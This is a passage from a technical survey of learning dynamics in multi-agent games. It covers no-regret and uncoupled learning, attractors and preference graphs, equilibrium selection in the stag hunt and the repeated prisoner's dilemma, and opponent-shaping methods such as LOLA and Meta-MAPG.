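| Own action | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
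| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Action B always earns 1/3 less than A, and D always earns 1/3 less than C, so B and D are strictly dominated. Suppose the two agents play (B, B) in half of the rounds and (D, D) in the other half. Each earns 2/3 per round. Always playing A would earn 1 against B and 0 against D, an average of 1/2, and always playing C would earn the same average. Coordination therefore gives both agents negative regret, even though they play only strictly dominated actions.

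Multiplicative-weights agents would not behave like this. A's score gains 1/3 on B's in every round, so with a step size of 0.1, the ratio of B's probability to A's falls by a factor of about 22,000 in 300 rounds. The example shows that the no-regret property alone does not rule out dominated actions. To predict what a particular learner does, we need to know more about its learning rule.

A stricter property, no swap regret, helps in one kind of self-play. Swap regret is how much more an agent could have earned by replacing each action with another throughout, for example by playing paper whenever it had played rock. Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider (2024) proved in *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play* that in almost all symmetric zero-sum games, two identical no-swap-regret learners with the same starting policy are close to the Nash equilibrium in all but a vanishing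 fraction of rounds.

The proof depends on the two agents always having the same policy. If each plays rock with probability $r_t$ in round $t$, both play rock with probability $r_t^2$. Low swap regret forces the average joint play towards the equilibrium, where the two choices are independent, so the average of $r_t^2$ must approach the square of the average of $r_t$. This is possible only if $r_t$ hardly varies. The argument fails if the agents start with different policies, and in matching pennies, where they have different roles. Ordinary no-regret learning is also not enough. In rock-paper-scissors, the average policy under multiplicative weights converges to the equilibrium but the policies themselves do not, even when both agents start with the same one.

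### Learners who do not know each other's payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that no rule in a large class of learning rules reaches the equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustment may depend on everyone's current policies and its own payoff function, but not on the other agents' payoff functions. Without this restriction the task would be easy, since the agents could calculate the equilibrium and move directly to it.

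Their proof uses a three-agent game introduced by James Jordan. Each agent chooses heads or tails and wants to differ from the next agent, with agent 1 coming after agent 3. Agent $i$ earns $a_i$ for heads against tails, 1 for tails against heads, and 0 for a match. Agent 1 is indifferent only if agent 2 plays heads with probability $a_1/(1+a_1)$. Each agent therefore has an equilibrium policy that depends on the previous agent's payoffs, which it does not know. If every $a_i$ is 1, all three agents play heads half the time.

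If we keep $a_1=a_2=1$ and vary $a_3$ slightly, agent 1's equilibrium probability changes to some $z$ near one half, while the other two stay at one half. A rule that reaches equilibrium in all of these games must leave agent 1 at rest at $z$. But agent 1's own payoffs are the same in all these games, and so is its rule. Therefore, whenever the others play one half, agent 1 must stay at any $z$ near one half and never corrects its own error. The same applies to agents 2 and 3.

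Follow-the-regularized-leader does not converge to mixed equilibria because, if no agent corrects its own error, growth in one direction must balance any shrinkage in another. Hart and Mas-Colell derive this obstacle from the agents' ignorance alone, without assuming that agents try to raise their payoffs.

The proof assumes that the rule is deterministic and smooth, runs in continuous time, depends only on the current policies, and shrinks small errors exponentially. It shows that any such uncoupled rule fails in some game arbitrarily close to Jordan's, though not necessarily in Jordan's game itself. The same failure can also occur with a strict equilibrium when agents choose from a continuous range. In a second example, two agents pick points in a disk, and near the centre each does best by being twice as far out as the other, in the same direction. Both agents choosing the centre is a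 strict equilibrium, but no uncoupled rule of this kind reaches the equilibrium in every nearby game.

Relaxing the assumptions helps to some extent. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) considers learners with additional internal variables, which can record trends in payoffs. For any given mixed equilibrium, some rule of this type stabilizes it, but every such rule fails to stabilize the mixed equilibrium of some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives an example in which a version of the replicator equation that anticipates changes can reach the mixed equilibrium of one four-agent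 game but not that of another with the same payoff matrices and the same equilibrium.

According to *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016), any uncoupled procedure needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of agents to guarantee even an approximate equilibrium, in games where each agent has just two actions.

### A ring of equilibria

Milionis and colleagues dropped the restriction on what agents know. They studied a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced, with three actions for each agent:

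| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Both agents playing action 1 is an equilibrium. From there, agent 2 can switch to action 3 without lowering its payoff. Agent 1 can then switch to action 2 without lowering its own, and four more such switches return the agents to where they began: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 1), (1, 1). The mixtures between neighbouring pairs are also equilibria, so these switches connect the equilibria in a closed ring.

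Milionis and colleagues require a rule to converge despite arbitrarily small errors. They call a point chain recurrent if play that starts there can return using occasional jumps, however small those jumps have to be. They look for a rule whose chain recurrent points are exactly the Nash equilibria, but no deterministic, continuous, memoryless rule has this property in the game above. Such a rule would eventually draw the whole space of policy pairs into a thin tube around the ring. This is impossible because the tube has a hole, and a continuous motion of this kind cannot create one in a space that has none.

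The condition about small errors is essential. If both agents walk straight towards (1, 1) and stop at any equilibrium on the way, every start leads to an equilibrium. But a tiny error at (2, 2) sends them on to (1, 1), and further tiny errors can carry them along the ring back to (2, 2). They may therefore repeatedly pass through policies that are not equilibria.

The ring depends on exact ties. For any nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that meets their condition, in which the agents move towards one chosen equilibrium at a speed proportional to what they could gain by deviating. However, the rule requires computing that equilibrium first, and no efficient method is known. Accepting approximate equilibria doesn't remove the problem. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no rule has exactly the $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibria as its chain recurrent points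 for any $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09, and for smaller $\varepsilon$ the same holds in a neighbourhood of similar games.

### Sets closed under better replies

Learners that never settle on one policy may still stop using some actions. Boone and Mertikopoulos look for a subset of actions for each agent such that an agent that moves outside its subset gets a lower payoff as long as the others stay within theirs. They call such a collection of subsets closed under better replies. A collection does not qualify if an agent can move outside its subset and break even.

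For example, suppose that each agent in matching pennies may also keep its coin in its pocket, which gives it a payoff of −2 whatever the other does. Heads and tails always give at least −1, so they form a closed set. Under multiplicative weights, the score of the pocket action falls behind the scores of heads and tails by at least 1 per round while the opponent plays only heads and tails. The probability of the pocket action therefore falls exponentially, although the agents never settle on a mixture of heads and tails.

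Boone and Mertikopoulos proved that such a product of subsets is stable and attracting under regularized learning if and only if it is closed under better replies. Their theorem covers full and bandit feedback, learners that extrapolate from recent payoffs, and constant step sizes. A closed set with only one action per agent is a strict equilibrium, so their theorem extends the strictness theorem from points to sets. Every game has at least one minimal closed set (one with no smaller closed set inside it), and these sets contain no strictly dominated actions.

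Cauvin and colleagues later found a gap in the proof that closed sets attract learners, because its distance measure did not always track closeness to the set. They repaired the proof for a continuous-time model with noise and regularizers that keep every action's probability above zero. Abbadi and colleagues proved the result for a wider class of regularizers in continuous time without noise. Both proofs are in continuous time, so the evidence for the discrete-time version is weaker than it first appeared.

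The prediction can also be uninformative. In ordinary matching pennies the only closed set is the whole game, which excludes nothing.

### Preference graphs

The preference graph has one node for each combination of pure actions. An arrow runs from one node to another if they differ in a single agent's action and that agent earns at least as much at the second, so a tie produces arrows in both directions. A sink component is a group of nodes that can all reach one another along arrows, with no arrow leading out of the group. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) surveys the uses of this graph and includes the result that every attractor of the replicator equation contains a sink component.

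In matching pennies the arrows run from (heads, heads) to (heads, tails), (tails, tails), (tails, heads) and back, so all four nodes form one sink component. The repeated prisoner's dilemma with three policies is more interesting. These are the average payoffs per round, again with a probability of 0.9 that another round follows:

| Own policy | Partner: tit-for-tat | Partner: always cooperate | Partner: always defect |
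|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1.4 | 5 | 1 |

Each column shows the arrows for an agent facing that partner. Against tit-for-tat, the two cooperative policies (tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation) tie, and defection leads to either of them. Against an unconditional cooperator, both cooperative policies lead to defection. Against a defector, unconditional cooperation leads to tit-for-tat, and both cooperative policies lead to defection.

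If both players start with tit-for-tat, one can switch to unconditional cooperation without changing its payoff. The other can then raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, after which the cooperator also gains by defecting. No arrow leaves mutual defection, and every node has a path to it, so it is the only sink component. Any attractor in this game must therefore include mutual defection. The graph does not show how long it takes to get there, and the first step is a tie, so payoffs alone give an agent no reason to take it.

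In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) predict where play will end by modelling it as a random walk along the graph's arrows, with probabilities proportional to the gains. Moves that leave an agent's payoff unchanged get a vanishingly small probability, because an agent makes them only by slow random drift. Hakim and colleagues can find the sink components in time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table, then calculate the probability of ending in each. In the repeated dilemma, a walk that starts from two tit-for-tat players ends at mutual defection with probability 1.

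The graph records only the order of payoffs, which is enough to identify the attractor in two-agent zero-sum games. Biggar and Shames proved that the replicator equation has exactly one attractor in such a game, the set of all policy pairs that put probability only on nodes in the unique sink component. In one of their examples with three actions per agent, raising a single payoff from 3 to 4 changes which actions the Nash equilibrium uses but does not change the attractor.

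Abbadi and colleagues examined how far this extends to other games. The pure action combinations in any attractor must be closed under better replies. For products of action subsets, the converse also holds. If a game has no ties and a path of better replies leads from every pure action combination to a pure equilibrium, its minimal attractors are exactly its strict equilibria. They cite a result that when there are many agents with few actions each, nearly all games with at least one pure equilibrium have such paths.

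For other sets, the order of payoffs may not be enough to determine whether learning stays nearby. Abbadi and colleagues constructed a game with three agents and two actions each, so its eight nodes are the corners of a cube. Seven of these corners form a set that is closed under better replies and spans three faces of the cube. At the corner of the top face directly above the excluded node, agent 3 would lose by moving down. But when the other two agents mix evenly, this loss is smaller than what agent 3 gains on average by moving down at the other corners of that face. Agent 3 therefore moves down, and play leaves the three faces for the interior, even if learning starts arbitrarily close to the set.

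Their remedy is a test that uses payoff sizes. For a node $\beta$ inside the set and a node $\alpha$ outside it, the test adds up what each agent would gain by switching alone from its action in $\beta$ to its action in $\alpha$. If no such pair has a positive total, and the set is closed under better replies, the region the set spans is an attractor of the replicator equation.

Jordan's game passes this test. If all three agents choose the same side, each wants to switch. At each of the other six nodes, exactly one agent wants to switch, and these switches form a cycle. For instance, from (heads, tails, tails), agent 2 switches to heads, and then agent 1 switches to tails. Moving from (heads, tails, tails) towards all tails lowers agent 1's payoff by 1. Moving towards all heads raises agent 2's payoff by 1 and lowers agent 3's by 1, for a total of zero. By symmetry, the total is 0 or −1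 everywhere on the cycle. Replicator learners that start close enough to the cycle therefore converge to it instead of the mixed equilibrium.

The test is sufficient but not necessary, since some attractors fail it. Even when the attractor is known, play inside it can vary. Abbadi and colleagues show four games that have the same preference graph and differ in a single payoff, yet their learners approach different parts of the policy space.

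### Mixed equilibria that learners can stay near

Learners circle the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies but move away from the one in the stag hunt. So and Ma connect this difference to whether the agents have a common interest in leaving the equilibrium.

Suppose two agents with two actions each are at a mixed equilibrium, and let $a$ and $b$ be small changes in their probabilities of the first action. Ignoring payoff terms that an agent's own choice cannot affect, their payoffs change by $p\,ab$ and $q\,ab$ for some constants $p$ and $q$. Each agent follows the gradient of its own payoff, so $da/dt$ is proportional to $p\,b$ and $db/dt$ to $q\,a$.

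If $p$ and $q$ have the same sign, as in the stag hunt (both are 4), the equilibrium is a saddle and some joint change benefits both agents. If they have opposite signs, as in matching pennies (4 and −4), one agent's gain is always the other's loss, and the learners circle the equilibrium.

A theorem by So and Ma about joint changes of policy extends one direction of this to any number of agents and actions. It requires uniform stability, which means that, to a first approximation, small deviations oscillate without growing or shrinking, however the agents rescale their gradients. This must hold throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The error of agents that use softened best responses then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, more slowly than near a strict equilibrium.

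The theorem holds only up to strategic equivalence, so it leaves out payoffs that an agent's own choices cannot affect, and these can be large. Suppose each agent in matching pennies also receives 10 whenever the other plays heads. Neither agent can influence its own bonus, so learning doesn't change, and play still circles the even mixture, where each agent's average payoff is 5. If both always played heads, one would receive 11 and the other 9.

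The implication also holds in only one direction. In Jordan's game, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the three agents' deviations from one half. Their payoffs change by $-2ab$, $-2bc$ and $-2ca$, again ignoring the parts of each agent's payoff that its own choice cannot affect. These changes cannot all be positive, because every two of $a$, $b$ and $c$ would need opposite signs, which is impossible for three numbers. No joint change therefore benefits everyone in this sense, yet the equilibrium is unstable. The agents earn a total of 1.5 at the equilibrium and 2 everywhere on the cycle that attracts nearby learners.

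## Which equilibrium learners reach when several are stable

The strictness theorem does not determine which equilibrium learners will reach when a game has several strict ones. The stag hunt has two, one in which each agent receives 4 and one in which each receives 3.

### Basins of attraction

In a single population, learning ends at the stag equilibrium if more than 3/4 of the population starts out hunting stag. These starting points are the equilibrium's basin of attraction. Two separate learners are less likely to reach stag. If their starting probabilities are spread evenly over all possible pairs, the replicator equations lead to stag from only about 16 per cent of them. A high starting probability for one agent can partly make up for a lower one for the other. If one agent starts by hunting stag with probability 0.9, the other has to start above about 0.54 for both to end up hunting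 stag.

Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff dominant because it gives every agent a higher payoff than the hare equilibrium. The hare equilibrium is risk dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, this means that hare is the better choice for an agent whose partner is equally likely to choose either action, because hare then earns 3 and stag earns 2 on average. The risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger basin in a single population of this kind. If a hare were worth 1 instead of 3, the stag equilibrium would be both payoff dominant and risk dominant, and the population would reach it from any starting share of stag hunters above 1/4.

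### Rare mistakes

If agents never stop making mistakes, the starting point eventually stops mattering, because some run of mistakes will carry the population out of any basin of attraction. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, analysed a finite population in which the more successful strategy spreads while individuals occasionally switch strategies at random. Peyton Young published a similar theory the same year. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive fraction of its time there as the probability of a mistake tends to zero.

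We can find the stochastically stable equilibrium by counting the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium. Suppose that 20 agents play the stag hunt and each compares the two actions against the population average. If everyone hunts hare, about 15 agents have to switch by mistake at the same time before stag becomes the better choice for the rest, whereas about 5 mistakes are enough to move the population from stag to hare. When each agent errs independently with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of leaving hare in a given period is proportional to $\varepsilon^{15}$ and the chance of leaving stag is proportional to $\varepsilon^{5}$. The population therefore spends almost all of its time at hare when mistakes are rare.

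Mailath and colleagues proved that in large populations this process favours the risk-dominant equilibrium in every symmetric two-action game with two symmetric strict equilibria. If both actions have the same worst-case payoff, the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the one with the higher payoff. In the stag hunt, the worst-case payoffs differ because a stag hunter may get 0 and a hare hunter always gets 3.

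The result depends on how agents make mistakes. If agents made mistakes with probability $\varepsilon^4$ at the stag equilibrium and $\varepsilon$ at the hare equilibrium, the probability of leaving stag would be proportional to $\varepsilon^{20}$, and stag would be selected.

Which equilibrium learners reach also depends on how they compare actions. In a model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, agents meet in random pairs and copy the action that earned more on average in the pairings that took place. If everyone hunts hare and two agents switch to stag by mistake, they earn 4 each if they meet, while everyone else earns 3, so two mistakes can be enough to move the population away from hare. Moving it away from stag takes about one mistake for every five agents. In a population of 20, for example, five hare hunters who each meet a stag hunter reduce the average payoff from stag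 to 2.7. Large populations therefore end up at stag. *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* gives a formula for the population size below which the risk-dominant action wins, which is five for this stag hunt. According to *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, very few models favour the efficient action over a risk-dominant one.

### How long selection takes

With a mistake probability of 0.01, a population of 20 needs five simultaneous mistakes to leave the stag equilibrium, which take about 700,000 periods on average to occur. A population of 100 needs 25, which take about $10^{27}$ periods, so it stays where it started for any realistic length of time.

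*Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (2008) credits Glenn Ellison with first stressing that the long-run equilibrium is relevant only if the population reaches it reasonably soon. Ellison compared a population in which everyone interacts with everyone to one arranged in a circle, where agents interact only with those nearby. In the first population, history determines the outcome.

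Suppose instead that each agent in the circle plays only with its two neighbours. A stag hunter with one neighbour who hunts hare earns 2 on average and would earn 3 from hare, so it switches. Two adjacent mistakes are therefore enough for hare hunting to spread in both directions, and it takes over a circle of 20 in nine more periods. With a mistake probability of 0.01, two adjacent agents make mistakes together about once every 500 periods in a circle of 20, and about once every 100 periods in a circle of 100, which has more adjacent pairs. Stag hunting doesn't spread in the same way, because a block of stag hunters among hare hunters shrinks from its edges.

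Local interaction thus answers the objection about time, but here it only speeds up convergence to the worse equilibrium. The speed depends on the shape of the network, and *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* shows that neither the number of partners per agent nor the total number of links is the key property. Signals that agents can send without lowering their payoffs can also move a population from the worse equilibrium to the better one, without requiring many agents to make mistakes at once.

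### Selection rules in games with many states

Most of this theory concerns games with a single simultaneous move. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends it to stochastic games, in which the agents' actions affect which state they face next. In its actor-critic framework, the critic estimates each agent's total reward for every combination of actions in every state. In each state, the actor treats these estimates as the payoffs of a one-move game and applies a selection rule from the older theory.

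One such rule is log-linear learning, in which a randomly chosen agent revises its action and picks each option with probability proportional to $\varepsilon^{-r}$, where $r is the payoff the option would bring. In a potential game, agents following this rule spend the most time at the combination of actions with the highest potential. The stag hunt's potential is 3 when both agents hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they spend 100 times as long both hunting hare as both hunting stag.

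A rule by Jason Marden and colleagues gives each agent a mood. A content agent almost always repeats its last action, while a discontented agent picks at random. After a change, an agent becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-r}$, where $r$ is its payoff, between 0 and 1, so agents that earn more are more likely to become content. Under a condition that rules out groups whose payoffs nobody else can influence, this rule favours the combination of actions with the highest total payoff, even if it is not an equilibrium. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, that would be mutual cooperation. A related rule favours the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

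Zhang and colleagues proved that each rule keeps its selection property in stochastic games with a fixed number of stages. In the last stage the payoffs are fixed, so the original theory applies and the critic's estimates of that stage's value converge. The payoffs in the previous stage therefore converge too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier stage.

They tested this on a two-stage stag hunt in which the agents had to hunt stag twice in a row to earn 3.75 each, while two hare hunters earned 1 each. In 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning concentrated on hare and the rule by Marden and colleagues concentrated on stag. This shows that a designer can choose the equilibrium by choosing the rule, provided every agent uses it. But the critic has to observe every agent's actions and store a value for every combination of those actions, and the theorem gives no bound on how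 long convergence takes.

### Independent learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Standard reinforcement learners have no built-in rule for selecting among equilibria, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma has several. Many studies let each agent condition its action only on the previous round. The table shows what five policies of this kind do.

| Policy | After both cooperated | After both defected | After only one defected |
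|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Grim trigger | cooperate | defect | defect |
| Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) | cooperate | cooperate | defect |
| Lose-shift | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | defect | copy the partner |

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two agents that learn separately, estimating the value of each action and occasionally exploring. When exploration is rare, only always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov can be equilibria for such learners. Tit-for-tat cannot, because exploration causes accidental defections. After one, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 per round with the payoffs used earlier. Forgiving the defection would restore 3 per round, so a patient learner learns to forgive.

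Grim trigger can sustain cooperation but rarely recovers it after a single accidental defection, because both agents would have to cooperate by accident in the same round. Two Pavlov players recover in two rounds. Both defect in the round after the accident, and then both cooperate again.

Pavlov is an equilibrium only when the temptation to defect is mild. A player who defects against Pavlov gains once, and then both players defect for one round. Let $T$ be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation and $P$ for mutual defection. The discount factor, which is the weight of the next round's reward relative to this round's, must exceed $(T-R)/(R-P)$. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 this ratio is 1, so Pavlov is not an equilibrium for any discount factor below 1. Barfuss and Meylahn used payoffs of 1.5, 1 and 0 in one of their environments, where a discount factor above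 0.5 is enough if exploration is rare.

Barfuss and Meylahn then measured how often learners reach Pavlov from random initial value estimates. Without noise, at most 40 to 50 per cent of starting points led there, and only if the learning rate and the exploration rate were both below about 0.1. With noisy learning from limited experience, the share rose above 80 per cent. The shares of runs at grim trigger and always defect first rose and then fell, and they hypothesise that noise dislodges learners from those policies more easily than from Pavlov. This resembles the count of mistakes in the stag hunt, except that here it favours the better outcome. Learning was slow. Agents that updated after every round took about a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, and agents that averaged over batches of experience took about 100,000.

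Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learning in self-play can move from always defect to Pavlov. Both players use the same table of estimates, and the initial estimates for cooperation have to be optimistic. For example, the payoffs could be 1.5, 1 and 0 with a discount factor of 0.6, and the initial estimate for cooperating could be 0.5 after mutual defection and 2 after mutual cooperation, with higher estimates for defecting in every state.

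1. Both sides defect and earn 0, so the estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks towards 0. Once it falls below 0.5, both sides cooperate after mutual defection. This is the lose-shift policy.
2. The two sides now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation sinks towards about 0.94. Once it falls below 2, both sides also cooperate after mutual cooperation, so they have arrived at Pavlov.
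3. They cooperate in every round, and the estimate for doing so rises towards 2.5, which confirms the policy.

With a single shared table and no exploration, both sides always switch together, so the agent never learns what happens when only one side cooperates. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to small exploration rates, where the result holds with high probability instead of certainty. In their simulations, no runs reached cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.2. A neural-network version, first trained against a random opponent, reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. Bertrand and colleagues call their proof's reliance on self-play its major limitation, although Barfuss and Meylahn's separate learners also cooperated in most runs. The same question arises for pricing algorithms, where cooperation between sellers means higher prices.

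Policy-gradient learners have done much worse. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. The learners averaged −1.98 over 50 runs, so they defected almost all the time. These results don't isolate the effect of the learning rule, because the policy that the Q-learners settled on was not an equilibrium in this game. A lone defector earned 0, which makes the ratio for Pavlov equal to 1 again.

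### Shaping the other agent's learning

Instead of treating its partner as part of the environment, an agent can take account of how its own policy changes what the partner will learn next. Foerster and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two policies and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the expected payoffs. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is about to take an ordinary gradient step of size $\eta$, and aims for a high payoff after that step. With its own step size $\delta$, its update is

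$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\bigr)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second multiplies how much agent 1 would benefit from a change in its partner's policy by how much agent 1 can influence that change.

Suppose the agents' parameters in the stag hunt are their probabilities of hunting stag, $x$ and $y$. Agent 1's ordinary gradient is $4y-3$, and LOLA adds the term $16\eta x$, which always points towards stag. If both agents use LOLA with $\eta = 0.1$ and start with the same probability, they move towards stag from any start above 0.54, compared with 0.75 under the ordinary gradient.

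In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the extra term is $-\eta(4-x)$, where $x$ is the probability of cooperating. It pushes agent 1 further towards defection, because a partner gains more from defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. LOLA can lead to cooperation only if the agents can react to earlier rounds. An agent that rewards cooperation and punishes defection gives its partner a gradient towards cooperating.

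Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents in the repeated dilemma learned tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent and averaged −1.06 per round when they could calculate exact gradients. When they estimated gradients from play, the probability fell to 66 per cent and the average to −1.17. When a LOLA agent was paired with an independent learner, it earned −1.28 and its partner earned −1.54, and both did better than two independent learners. LOLA agents also converged to the mixed equilibrium of repeated matching pennies in nearly 99 per cent of runs, while independent learners with exact gradients never did.

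The harder test of LOLA was the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins. Each agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes and loses 2 points when its partner takes a coin of the agent's own colour. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they could read their partner's parameters, but only about 60 per cent of the time when they had to infer its policy from its behaviour.

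LOLA's assumption about the partner is wrong whenever the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape its partner without adapting to the partner's attempts to shape it. LOLA can therefore move away from stable points of the original game, where its extra term need not be zero. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that assumed its partner used LOLA, but this brought no gain. Against a LOLA agent it earned −1.17, compared with −1.04 for each agent when two LOLA agents played each other in the same experiment.

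Later methods drop the explicit model of the partner's next step or replace it with something cheaper. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Model-Free Opponent Shaping treats the partner's whole course of learning as the environment of a higher-level agent, which can then aim for long-term effects instead of looking one step ahead. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which changes only the advantage that an ordinary policy-gradient method uses. For agent $i$ at time $t$, with discount factor $\gamma$ and shaping strength $\beta$, the new advantage is

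$$A^{*}_{i,t} = A_{i,t} + \beta\gamma \sum_{j\neq i}\Bigl(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_{i,k}\Bigr)A_{j,t}.$$

The inner sum measures whether earlier actions have gone well for agent $i$. If they have, the formula favours actions that also benefit the other agents, and if they have gone badly, it favours actions that harm those agents. This is a form of reciprocity that extends to more than two agents and to continuous actions.

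### Cooperation from a mixed pool of partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without an explicit shaping term. Their agents used sequence models, networks that read the whole history of a game and can adapt during it without changing their weights. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a random policy with one round of memory, without being told which kind of partner it had. In games of 100 rounds, the agents converged to cooperation under two learning algorithms.

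The agents ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues told them who their partner was or removed the random policies from the pool. To find out why the mixed pool worked, the researchers split the process into steps. They first trained an agent only against random policies, and it learned to identify its partner and switch to a best response during the game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, making cooperation the other's best reply while keeping the larger share of the reward. Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other, and both became more cooperative.

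The mechanism therefore resembles LOLA's, except that adaptation during the game replaces the partner's gradient step. However, the games had a fixed length of 100 rounds. When the last round is known, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome in theory, because neither agent has a reason to cooperate in round 100, and therefore none in round 99, and so on. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as long enough to approximate an endless game for small networks, so these agents may have cooperated partly because they had not learned to exploit the ending.

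### Entering the better basin

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) connect shaping to basins of attraction in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*. They study Meta-MAPG, a method by Kim and colleagues that accounts for several future learning steps. Its update is the sum of the ordinary policy gradient, an own-learning term for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and a peer-learning term for how that policy affects the other agents' later updates.

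The own-learning term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent's payoff has a slope in its own parameters. The peer-learning term generally does not, so it can change which starting points lead to the equilibrium. The theorem requires the correction to pull towards the target equilibrium from every direction nearby. Let $\mu$ be the strength of the ordinary pull towards the equilibrium, $\mu_M$ the strength of the correction's pull, $\lambda$ the correction's weight, and $L$ a limit on how fast the pull can change. The radius within which the proof guarantees convergence then grows from $\mu/2L$ to $(\mu+\lambda\mu_M)/2L$. This region lies inside the basin of attraction, and the whole basin need not grow by the same amount.

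A permanent correction also shifts the point where learning converges by an amount proportional to $\lambda$. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose shaping first, then fading out the correction. If the agents are inside the target's region by then and stay there, ordinary policy gradient takes them to the original equilibrium.

They tested each part of the update separately with simple policies, using the same 100 random seeds for every method:

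| Method | Stag hunt, runs reaching stag | Repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperative runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| Full Meta-MAPG | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning term accounts for essentially all of the gain. On a grid of 441 starting points in the stag hunt, Meta-MAPG reached stag from 72 that had led to hare, and from every point that had already led to stag. Larger steps alone did not explain this, because policy gradient with steps of matching size still reached stag from only 27 per cent of the grid. Shcherbinin and colleagues did not measure the theorem's condition itself, but found that the first correction pointed closely towards stag on average. Fading the correction out made no detectable difference, with 42.5 per cent of runs reaching stag, compared with 41.25 per cent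 under a constant correction.

With neural networks, the advantage mostly disappeared. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked where two separated cooks must cooperate, the median return over 25 runs was zero both with the peer-learning term and with an ordinary policy-gradient method. The peer-learning term had a higher mean, 4.77 against 3.10, but nearly all of that 4.77 came from a single run that scored 117. The ordinary method learned the task in four runs. When the correction stopped at a fixed time, none of the 25 runs learned it, probably because the agents had not reached the right basin by then. In a neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every method ended in mutual defection.

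## Threats that are never tested

In games with several moves, an agent's off-path choices can shape the outcome even though they don't lower its payoff. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. They split the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise.

Suppose the sum is 40 coins and the responder decides separately, for every offer from 1 to 40, whether it would accept. If the proposer always offers 1, only the answer to that offer affects the responder's payoff. A responder that accepts it earns one coin however it answers the other 39 offers, which it can do in $2^{39}$ ways, about 550 billion. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, notes that most games with several moves have no strict equilibrium for this reason. In Go, the moves a program would choose in positions it does not meet in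 self-play likewise have no effect on its self-play results.

### Threats, dominance and mistaken beliefs

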